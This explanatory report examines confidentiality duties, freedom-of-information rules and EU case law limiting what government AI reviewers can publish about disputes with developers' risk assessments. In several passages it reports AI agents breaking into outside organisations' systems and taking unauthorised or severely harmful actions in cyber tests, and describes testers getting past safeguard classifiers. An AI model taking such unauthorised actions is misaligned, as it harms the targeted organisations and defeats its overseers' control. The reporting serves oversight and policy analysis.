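# Confidentiality duties on government AI reviewers and the limits on what they publish

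## What do government reviewers see, and what would a public disagreement contain?

Several governments have set up bodies that examine advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and the documents in which AI companies describe those models' dangers. A government reviewer may be one of these bodies or an expert it appoints. The bodies' staff sometimes work on a model before the public can use it, and they may read the developer's risk assessment, which is the company's written account of what harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is, and why the safeguards suffice. They do not always accept that account. How much of this they can tell the public depends on secrecy laws, contracts, security classification and freedom-of-information rules, which differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules limit disclosure because companies compete with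 one another and because some of what they hand over would help an attacker.

### The three main reviewers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's law-firm briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

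The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Companies share their models with it voluntarily, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to compel them. That mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has nonetheless rejected calls for mandatory testing, arguing that British rules could make the country lose access to foreign technology, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports.

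The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and now rest on updated memoranda of understanding.

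### What developers hand over

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can start by asking a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. For the most capable models, the provider must also document systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm, and what it does about that risk. Developers that signed the Commission's 2025 code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each such model that includes their risk assessment. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine.

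If the paperwork is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office do this itself or through independent experts, using a programming interface or the source code. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission began using its new powers within weeks of getting them, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

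The fullest public list of what voluntary reviewers receive comes from a developer. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company describes giving the two bodies:

- prototypes of safeguards before they went live;
- several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, plus "helpful-only" variants that do not refuse harmful requests, so that testers could measure what the model is able to do;
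- details of the safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports and the content policy down to specific prohibited requests;
- live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model.

The reviewers' own accounts, though limited, agree with this. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and safeguard details. The voluntary lists contain less about the developer's reasoning on how likely harm is. But Anthropic says the reviewers tested its assumptions and found places where its threat models might need more evidence, so they must have seen some of that reasoning. A threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause harm with a model,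 by which steps, and how badly.

### Five kinds of disagreement

A reviewer may disagree with the developer about the evidence, the threat model, the likelihood or severity of harm, the adequacy of the safeguards, or the decision to release. An outsider would need to see more of the developer's material to follow some of these disagreements than others.

A reviewer might dispute a company's evidence by writing, for example, "Twenty test runs are too few to rule this out." Something close to this happened in 2026, when the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A bare verdict of "insufficient"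 reveals almost nothing about the documents, but it also gives an outside expert very little to work with. To see whether the gap matters, the expert would need to know which test the company ran, how often and on which version of the model. Unless the company has already published those facts, a reviewer who included them would be disclosing material from the company's file.

A public disagreement about a threat model often needs to reveal little about the developer. One sentence may be enough to tell readers what the company left out: "The company considers only lone amateurs; we would add trained chemists with a laboratory." Many developers already describe their threat models in the reports they publish with a new model. The government's own secrets are the harder problem. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government argued that only governments can test for national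 security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. If a reviewer worries about trained chemists because of an intelligence report, the company's permission to publish would not help.

A reviewer disputing likelihood or severity might write, "We rate this risk as moderate, where the company rates it as low." That reveals only the company's rating. Explaining the disagreement takes more detail, because a test result means little without the test conditions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 10 of 122 runs in a set of cyber tests. But the institute had switched internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and said the set-up did not reflect commercial use. Reading 10 in 122 as the accident rate in normal use would be badly misleading. A reviewer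 who wants to dispute a likelihood in public therefore has to describe the configuration it tested, which may be private.

A full explanation carries the most risk when it concerns safeguards. "Our testers got past the filter within a day" reveals only that the filter failed. To judge how serious the failure is, a reader needs to know which filter it was, what sort of request got through, and whether the repair holds, and a complete answer is close to a set of instructions for the next attacker. A partial explanation is possible. Anthropic itself published the broad types of weakness that CAISI and AISI had found in its classifiers, and it reported that it had patched some and had restructured its safeguards in response to another. But Anthropic chose the timing and wording, and it was describing a collaboration it was pleased with, so this is weak evidence of what a developer would accept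 from a reviewer who thought the repairs inadequate.

The last kind of disagreement concerns the decision to release, as in "We would have delayed this model." A reviewer can say this without using developer material if the model is already on the market, but saying it about a secret model discloses that the model exists. Not every reviewer is in a position to say it. AISI's founding paper states that the institute will not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. The Commission does have a formal say. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it can restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In Britain, by contrast, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not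 guarantee any action when public and company safety assessments differ.

So a reviewer can state any of the five in one sentence that reveals little or no confidential material. Explaining the reasons reveals more, most of all for safeguards. The more facts the developer has already published, the less the reviewer has to reveal, since a reviewer who disputes a public claim needs to add only its own side of the argument.

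### Why a reviewer may stay silent

When a public body does not explain its view of a model, people tend to attribute this to "confidentiality". That word covers several restrictions, which do not all forbid the same acts.

A confidentiality duty forbids disclosure, and officials who break one may lose their jobs or face prosecution, depending on the law. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, for example, binds the Commission and the experts who work for it. Such duties commonly protect trade secrets, and many also cover other commercial information that a company gave in confidence. In both EU and US law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact settings of a classifier could well qualify. Marking a document "confidential" does not make it a trade secret, and information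 that the company has published no longer qualifies.

Freedom-of-information laws require public bodies to release the records they hold on request unless an exemption applies. In the UK and the US, an exemption generally permits the body to refuse the request but, unlike a confidentiality duty, does not by itself forbid release. Some exemptions also carry a public interest test, in which the body weighs the benefit of disclosure against the harm that the exemption guards against. A body that refuses a request under an exemption may therefore still have been free to release the records.

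A reviewer that depends on voluntary access may also agree with the developer on what it will publish and when. Outsiders often cannot tell what it agreed to. For example, the US administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with AI companies, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website. A memorandum of understanding may be unenforceable in court, but it can still restrain the reviewer, because a developer that feels let down can decline to share its next model.

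Governments classify information whose release could damage national security, whether or not a company regards it as commercially sensitive. The same reviewer can do both classified and unclassified work. CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, while NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the renamed centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations.

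Finally, a body may choose not to speak even when no rule prevents it. In September 2026 the Commission would not say which versions of the models in question were available in the EU, as Cornelißen notes, and the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received her first requests. Neither account mentions a legal bar, although there may have been one. Higher officials can also make the choice, as when White House officials directed CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

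| Source of silence | Effect on the reviewer | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to disclose | Forbids release | The legislature, by changing the law; often the developer, by consenting |
| Disclosure exemption (UK and US) | Permits refusal of a request | The body itself; on appeal, a court or, in the UK, the information commissioner or a tribunal |
| Contractual promise | Holds the body to the agreed terms | The developer, by agreeing to release or to new terms |
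| Security classification | Forbids release to people without clearance | The authority that classified the material, or one above it |
| Choice | None in law | The body itself, or whoever directs it |

Several of these restrictions can apply to one document. If a developer consents to the release of a test report, that ends both the duty and the promise to keep it confidential, but the report will remain unpublished if its reasoning relies on a classified annex.

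### Supplied information and the reviewer's own findings

Much depends on whether information came from the developer or the reviewer. The developer supplies safeguard designs, internal test scores and risk assessments, while the reviewer produces its own test results and the conclusions it draws from them.

Ticong's article on Mythos 5.1, a model that Anthropic had kept from AISI before its release, includes both AISI's own findings and figures from the company. In its own tests, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of which involved the earlier model Mythos 5. Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of its own simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, against roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. If Anthropic had given AISI those percentages in private, AISI would have held them as supplied information, but its count would still have been its own finding. The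 two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not amount to a disagreement. Reviewers can publish their own findings quickly when they are free to. AISI released its results within six days of Anthropic announcing the first Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The law often distinguishes between information an agency receives and judgements its reviewers make. The US freedom-of-information exemption for confidential business information applies to what an agency obtained from a person outside the federal government, and the British exemption for information given in confidence covers only what a public body obtained from somebody else. As worded, neither exemption covers a reviewer's own judgement, such as "this evidence does not support a low rating". Other exemptions, for national security or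 for harm to commercial interests, can still cover it.

In practice the two kinds mix. Suppose testers use live scores from the developer to measure how often they can get past a classifier. The success rate is their own result, but a skilled reader might infer from it the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, which the developer would call a trade secret. A transcript is even harder to categorize, because the reviewer wrote the prompts and the developer's unreleased model generated the replies. Even the sentence "we rate this risk higher than the company does" combines the reviewer's judgement with a fact about the company's assessment that may not be public.

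## What does Article 78 of the EU AI Act forbid, and what does it leave open?

Article 78 is the AI Act's general confidentiality duty. It forbids the AI Office from revealing protected information about a developer, but does not ban it from telling the public that it disagrees with that developer. But a useful disagreement refers to facts, and Article 78 does not define which facts are confidential. The best guidance comes from EU court cases about banks and investment firms.

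### Who has to keep quiet, and since when

Article 78 binds the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. That phrase is broad enough to cover the Commission's outside experts and the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, under the timetable in Article 113. Some websites give the wrong date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, an online copy of the text, has 2 August 2026, which is when the Act in general began to apply. The European Commission confirms that in the year between those dates, before it could fine anyone, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Article 78 already protected what they handed over.

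The EU amended the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows no change to the wording of Article 78. The postponements explained in the law's preamble (Council of the EU, 2026) concern the requirements for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

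A second duty comes from Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which binds members of EU institutions and committees and EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. The duty covers, in particular, information about companies, their business relations and their costs. Because the treaty outranks the AI Act, an exception in the Act cannot release an official from this duty.

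The EU can have to pay compensation for a breach of confidentiality. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had told the Commission about his employer's anticompetitive practices, and the Commission then gave the company documents that helped it identify him. The Court of Justice ordered compensation for half of his losses.

### The five protected interests

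Article 78(1) requires authorities to handle "information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities" in a way that protects five interests. The words "in particular" introduce the list, so other interests may count too.

| Protected interest | What in a published disagreement could harm it |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code | Classifier settings, unpublished test scores, features of an unreleased model |
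| Effective implementation of the Act, for example through inspections and investigations | Test questions that the AI Office wants to use again, or its plan for an inquiry |
| Public and national security | A working method for getting past a safeguard |
| Criminal or administrative proceedings | An accusation that the company has had no chance to answer |
| Classified information | A threat model based on intelligence reports |

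Only the first row protects the developer's own commercial interests, so even if the developer consents, publication could still spoil an investigation or help an attacker. The Act's preamble, reproduced beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, gives the purpose of confidentiality as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

Article 78 protects trade secrets except in "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 law that lets companies sue people who take or reveal their secrets. Under Article 5, a court must reject such a lawsuit if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, or was revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It must also reject lawsuits against workers who shared a secret with their representatives as part of those representatives'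 work, and against anyone who was protecting another legitimate interest that the law recognises.

The AI Office would be unwise to depend on this exception to publish a trade secret that shows a developer hiding a danger, although the text could be read to permit it. The directive deals with defendants in lawsuits, and it is unclear how a public authority would rely on it. The exception also applies only to the first row of the table, so the office would still have to protect security and any pending proceedings. Article 339 of the treaty contains no matching exception.

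### Limits on collection, and the freedom to warn

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A developer can use the "strictly necessary" limit to resist a broad request. If the AI Office deletes a developer's test logs after a review, it may struggle to defend its disagreement with the developer when challenged years later. The deletion rule concerns "the data collected", so the office could presumably keep its own report.

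Article 78(3) mainly protects exchanges about AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, and has little bearing on general-purpose models. Article 78(5) lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The Commission could use this to compare conclusions privately with other governments. It is doubtful whether AISI and CAISI qualify, since neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense.

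Article 78(4) is the most promising provision for a reviewer who wants to speak publicly. It does not affect the Commission's rights and obligations on "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings". If a model on the market were helping criminals break into hospitals, Article 78 would be a poor reason to withhold a warning.

Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to warn without creating new ones, and the Act does not define a warning. Articles 88 to 94, which set out the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models, include no express power to warn the public, so the Commission would have to base a warning on its general freedom to inform people about its work. A disagreement is also not always a warning. "This model is dangerous in its current form" fits the word well, but "we rate the risk as moderate and the company rates it as low" may not.

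### Does the duty cover the AI Office's own findings?

Everything so far assumes that the AI Office "obtained" the information. Lawyers could argue either way about whether "obtained" includes information the office works out for itself.

On a narrow reading, an authority obtains documents from a company but forms its own opinions, so Article 78 does not cover a sentence such as "this evidence does not support a low rating". On a wide reading, an authority also obtains test results by running tests, since the article does not require information to come from the developer. The wide reading fits the text better, at least for test results. Articles 53 and 55, on developers' documentation, refer to information "obtained pursuant to this Article", while Article 78 refers more broadly to information obtained in carrying out "tasks and activities". Article 78 is also meant to protect investigations,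 which would be hard if an investigator's own notes had no protection.

Article 78 requires authorities to respect confidentiality, but a finding can fall within the article's scope without being confidential. In *Baumeister* (2018, case C-15/16), the Court of Justice held that information in a financial supervisor's file is not automatically confidential, whether it appears in documents the company supplied or in the supervisor's own statements.

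### The courts' tests for confidential information

The older of the two leading cases is *Bank Austria* (2006, case T-198/03). The Commission had fined a group of Austrian banks for running a cartel and wanted to publish its decision. Bank Austria objected, and the court, now called the General Court, sided with the Commission. It held that professional secrecy covers information only if:

- only a limited number of people know it;
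- disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to somebody else;
- the interest that disclosure would harm is objectively worthy of protection.

The Commission must also weigh that interest against the public interest in EU institutions working as openly as possible.

Suppose the AI Office wants to publish one sentence about a model that is already on sale: "We do not share the developer's published conclusion that this model's cyber risk is acceptable." Few people know the office's opinion before it is published, so it is secret in that sense. Serious harm is harder to establish. The developer could point to lost customers or a fall in its share price, but it would have to explain why one sentence of disagreement would do serious damage when anyone else can already criticize its risk assessment.

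Another question is whether the developer's interest deserves protection. In *Bank Austria*, the court saw no legitimate interest in hiding the details of an infringement for which the Commission had fined a company. A disagreement usually arises long before any such finding, which helps the developer. In *Pergan* (2007, case T-474/04), the same court ruled against the Commission, which wanted to publish passages implicating Pergan in a cartel. The decision was not addressed to Pergan, so the company could not challenge those passages in court. The AI Office is therefore safer saying "we think the risk is higher" than saying "the company broke the law" before it has heard the company's defence.

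In *Baumeister*, an investor who had lost money in a German firm that ran a pyramid scheme asked the national supervisor for its documents on the firm. The Court of Justice held that information in such a file is confidential if it is not public and disclosing it is likely to harm whoever supplied it, a third party or the proper functioning of the supervisory system. The Court added that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. Five years is a long time for AI developers, which replace their models every few months.

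The *Baumeister* test is in some ways stricter for a reviewer who wants to publish. It does not require the harm to be serious, and a statement that does not harm the developer may still be confidential if it would harm supervision, for example by revealing which weakness the AI Office was about to investigate. But a general fear that companies will cooperate less should not be enough to make a statement confidential, because then the court's refusal to treat the whole file as secret would have little effect.

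Neither judgment concerned AI, and *Baumeister* interpreted a directive on financial markets, so applying them to Article 78 is an argument by analogy. On that basis, the sample sentence would probably be lawful as long as it did not disrupt an investigation. Adding the developer's unpublished test scores would need much more justification.

### What developers send, and what they publish

The sample sentence relies on the developer having published its conclusion. The EU's 2025 code of practice makes publication likely but does not guarantee it.

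Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company that has signed the code gives the AI Office two kinds of document. Its framework explains how it assesses and manages systemic risk across its models. Its model report applies that framework to one model, and is normally due by the time the model reaches the EU market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards and the conclusions of outside evaluators. In it, the company must also justify its decision to go ahead with the model, stating the safety margin it allowed and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

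The public gets less information, because signatories promise to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but a company doesn't have to publish one if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process.

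The developer therefore makes the first decision about what stays secret. If its summary leaves out a risk, a reviewer may disclose something from the file just by naming that risk. The code binds companies and does not require the AI Office to publish its own assessment alongside the developer's summary.

Developers that have not signed have made no such promise, but they must still give the AI Office technical documentation on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act apply Article 78 to documentation that the office obtains under them, so its confidentiality protections also cover companies that refuse to sign.

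### What changes when the Commission prepares a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules that apply once the Commission opens formal proceedings. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its rules on model testing apply whether or not the Commission has opened proceedings.

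Article 3 of the regulation covers the independent experts the Commission appoints to test models. They must promise to keep sensitive information confidential in line with Article 78 and maintain security protocols while they serve. They must also comply with Article 339 of the treaty. This fills a gap, because Article 339 mentions officials and committee members but not outside contractors. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. The regulation gives experts no right to publish a separate opinion based on the file, even if they disagree with both the Commission and the developer.

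The Commission can also keep information from the developer. Under Article 2, it may require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

Article 8 governs access to the Commission's file. When the Commission intends to impose a fine, it first sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company may then ask to see the evidence. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company can normally see the documents without redactions, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. Access does not extend to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. These rules are meant to let the company defend itself, so members of the public have to request documents under the EU's separate access-to-documents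 law.

Article 9 explains how a company claims confidentiality and how the Commission can overrule it:

1. The Commission may require the company to mark the passages that it considers secret, and may set a deadline for marking passages in one of the Commission's own decisions.
2. It may set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, supply a non-confidential version and briefly describe every passage it has removed.
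3. If the company does not do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
4. If the Commission decides that it may disclose the information after all, it tells the company that it will do so unless the company objects within one week.
5. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure. That date must be at least one week after it notifies the company.

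The final week gives the company time to ask the General Court to block the disclosure. In step 4, the Commission can reject a claim because the information is not confidential, or because there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". The second ground could apply even to a genuine trade secret. It is unclear whether public safety would count as such an interest, because the regulation's preamble discusses disclosure in terms of a company's right to be heard, although the wording of Article 9 contains no such restriction.

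All this applies only to information that the Commission obtained for proceedings it opened with a view to imposing a fine. The Commission can demand documents, hold a structured dialogue and test a model without opening such proceedings. In these routine reviews, Article 78 and the treaty still protect secrets, but the developer has no standard deadline for justifying its confidentiality claims, and the Commission has no set procedure for rejecting them. A company could mark a whole model report as confidential, and months might pass before anyone had to decide which parts qualified.

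The Commission could borrow a procedure from competition law. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986, case 53/85), the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor that had complained about the company. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have let the company state its views, adopted a reasoned decision and given the company a chance to go to court. Following the same steps in a routine review would take time but lower the risk of a successful legal challenge.

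### The first requests for information

The Commission did not have to open such proceedings to send its first formal requests under the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent them on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety obligations.

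A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen said the Commission had left some developers out because it was already in close contact with them. A few days later, she said it was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, 2026, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*).

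She was fairly open about the security questions. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission felt able to describe its own questions, which contain no company's secrets. But an honest answer about outside safety recommendations would show where a developer and its testers had disagreed, and Article 78 could protect much of that answer.

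The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called them a first test of enforcement. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in that case, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act does not, for example, cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. If an incident fell outside the Act, officials who had received documents about it would still be bound by professional secrecy under the treaty.

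### No duty to publish decisions on models

If one of these inquiries ends in a formal decision, the Act does not require the Commission to publish it. The articles on general-purpose models contain no such duty, even for a fine, and the 2026 implementing regulation does not add one. Article 101 only provides for the Commission to inform, "as appropriate", the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

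The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has stricter publication rules. Under its Article 80, the Commission must publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, non-compliance and fines. It must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, while protecting confidential information.

Lawmakers copied this approach into the AI Act in July 2026, but only for AI systems. The new Article 75d, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. If the office found fault with both the chatbot and the underlying model, it would have to publish its decision on the chatbot but could withhold its decision on the model. When a company avoids a fine by promising to fix a problem with an AI system, the office must publish the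 decision that makes the promise binding, but nothing in the Act requires it to do so for a model.

The lack of a duty to publish decisions about models does not bar the Commission from publishing them. A developer might argue that lawmakers left models out on purpose and that the Commission should therefore keep those decisions private. But in *Bank Austria*, the court held that EU institutions may generally publish the acts they adopt unless a rule, such as professional secrecy, prevents it. The implementing regulation also implies publication, since there would otherwise be little reason to let companies mark secret passages in the Commission's own decisions.

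A rule like Article 80 for models would still leave many disagreements hidden, because it would apply only to formal decisions. A developer that changes its safeguards after a few private meetings with the AI Office may never receive one.

### Do developers need stronger protection?

Developers have reasons to want tighter confidentiality rules. When Google agreed to sign the code of practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. That worry has some basis, because Article 2 of the regulation adopted a year later lets the Commission ask for source code, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission's testers may receive as much access as the developer's own employees. A company cannot recall stolen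 weights, and its answers about how it prevents theft would help a thief.

Outside experts are a particular weak point. Before appointing one, the European Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not stop the expert from joining a competitor afterwards. The rules are stricter for outside advisers who read the Commission's file on a company's behalf. For three years after the investigation, these advisers must tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor. Developers could reasonably ask for the same rule for outside experts.

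Companies also argue that they will write less candid reports if they expect the contents to become public. Critics of secrecy can answer that the Act already punishes incomplete or misleading replies with fines. That is a good answer for facts the Commission has requested, but a weaker one for doubts and informal estimates that a developer could leave out of a report, because the Commission cannot easily ask about concerns it does not know about.

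The critics' better argument is that the AI Office can usually publish a disagreement without revealing any of the material developers most want to protect. For example, it can say that it finds a safety margin too small without releasing the model's weights. The current arrangement also favours the developer, which publishes a summary it has edited itself, while the AI Office has no obligation to add its own view. Stronger protection for source code, weights and security plans would meet the industry's most serious concern without preventing the office from publishing its conclusions.

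## Can the public obtain the EU's assessments through access-to-documents law?

The AI Office does not have to publish its view of a model, but EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, can ask for it. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote. They can therefore request a developer's risk report or an official's note disagreeing with it. There is no public record of anyone requesting either. The closest precedent is a journalist's request for a risk report by the social media company X. The European Ombudsman agreed with him that the Commission had handled the request badly, but after more than two and a half years he still had only the version that X had edited.

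### From the first request to the court

The procedure comes from the regulation and from the detailed rules that the European Commission (2024) adopted for applying it.

1. The applicant describes the documents and does not have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, and can take another 15 if the request is complex.
2. Officials check the documents against the regulation's exceptions. If a company wrote a document and the answer is not obvious, they give the company at least five working days to comment. If it does not reply, they decide without it.
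3. The Commission releases the document, refuses it, or gives partial access by blacking out the protected passages.
4. After a full or partial refusal, the applicant has 15 working days to file a "confirmatory application", which asks the Commission's Secretariat-General to review the decision.
5. If that fails, the applicant can sue in the General Court, normally within two months, or complain to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The court can annul a refusal, while the Ombudsman can only make recommendations. A complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the deadline for suing.

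A company can also go to court if the Commission plans to release a document over its objection. The company has ten working days to seek an order blocking the release.

Asking for a review is often worthwhile. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026) counts 6,434 first applications and 697 confirmatory applications, which ask for a review. At the first stage, the Commission refused 22.8 percent of the requested documents outright and released 48.7 percent in part. On review, it changed its answer at least partly for about two-thirds of documents. But these averages are a poor guide to AI files, because the most common reason for withholding was to protect personal data. The exception for investigations made up 8 percent of the exceptions applied at the first stage and 21.5 percent on review.

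Several exceptions could apply to an AI file:

| Exception | What it might cover | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | A method for getting past a safeguard | No |
| Commercial interests | Unpublished test scores | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | The AI Office's list of suspected failings | Yes |
| Unfinished decisions | A draft opinion on whether to restrict a model | Yes, and the harm must be serious |
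| Internal opinions after a decision | A note by an official whose view did not prevail | Yes, and the harm must be serious |

Unlike most British and American exemptions, the EU's exceptions require the institution to refuse a request if disclosure would cause the harm in question, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. They apply only to requests, so they do not stop the Commission from publishing its own conclusions unprompted.

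The applicant has to show that a public interest exists and how disclosure would serve it. A general appeal to transparency usually fails. A stronger argument would be, for example, that hospitals are deciding whether to adopt a model and the developer's public summary leaves out the test that the AI Office disputes.

### Refusing a whole class of documents

Officials normally have to examine each document and explain how its release would cause harm. For certain classes of document, the EU courts let them presume harm instead, which is called a general presumption of non-disclosure. The applicant, who has not seen the document, must then show that the presumption does not apply to it or that there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. The Commission does not have to offer partial access to a document that the presumption covers, but it must still tell the applicant which documents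 it holds, unless a list would itself reveal too much.

The courts have accepted presumptions against disclosure for files on state aid, mergers, cartels, possible breaches of EU law by member states, and fraud investigations. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that the rules for these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and require the Commission to keep it confidential. If anyone could get the same papers through Regulation 1049/2001, those restrictions would be pointless.

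The Commission refused to release its correspondence with Romanian authorities about the country's annulled 2024 presidential election. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access*, the Commission cited four conditions for a presumption from the case law. The documents must belong to the same set, specific access rules must apply to them, and they must relate to a procedure that needs protection. The fourth condition concerns procedures in which companies have to hand over potentially sensitive information. In these procedures, the Commission may protect the companies' commercial interests together with its investigation.

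The Commission's 2024 rules go further than the judgments. They list procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies) "and comparable administrative procedures". The list doesn't include the AI Act, but the Commission could easily call an AI Act investigation comparable. In December 2025 the Ombudsman noted that no EU court had recognised a presumption for Digital Services Act files. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* quotes internal guidance in which the Commission describes refusing some types of documents without individual assessment, even where the courts have "not (yet)" established a presumption. In November 2025, two challenges to the 2024 rules were pending before the General Court, one by a group of applicants led by De Capitani and the other by the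 environmental group ClientEarth.

### The request for X's risk report

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must send a report on the assessment to the Commission, undergo an independent audit, and publish the report within three months of receiving the auditor's findings. They may remove confidential information from the public version.

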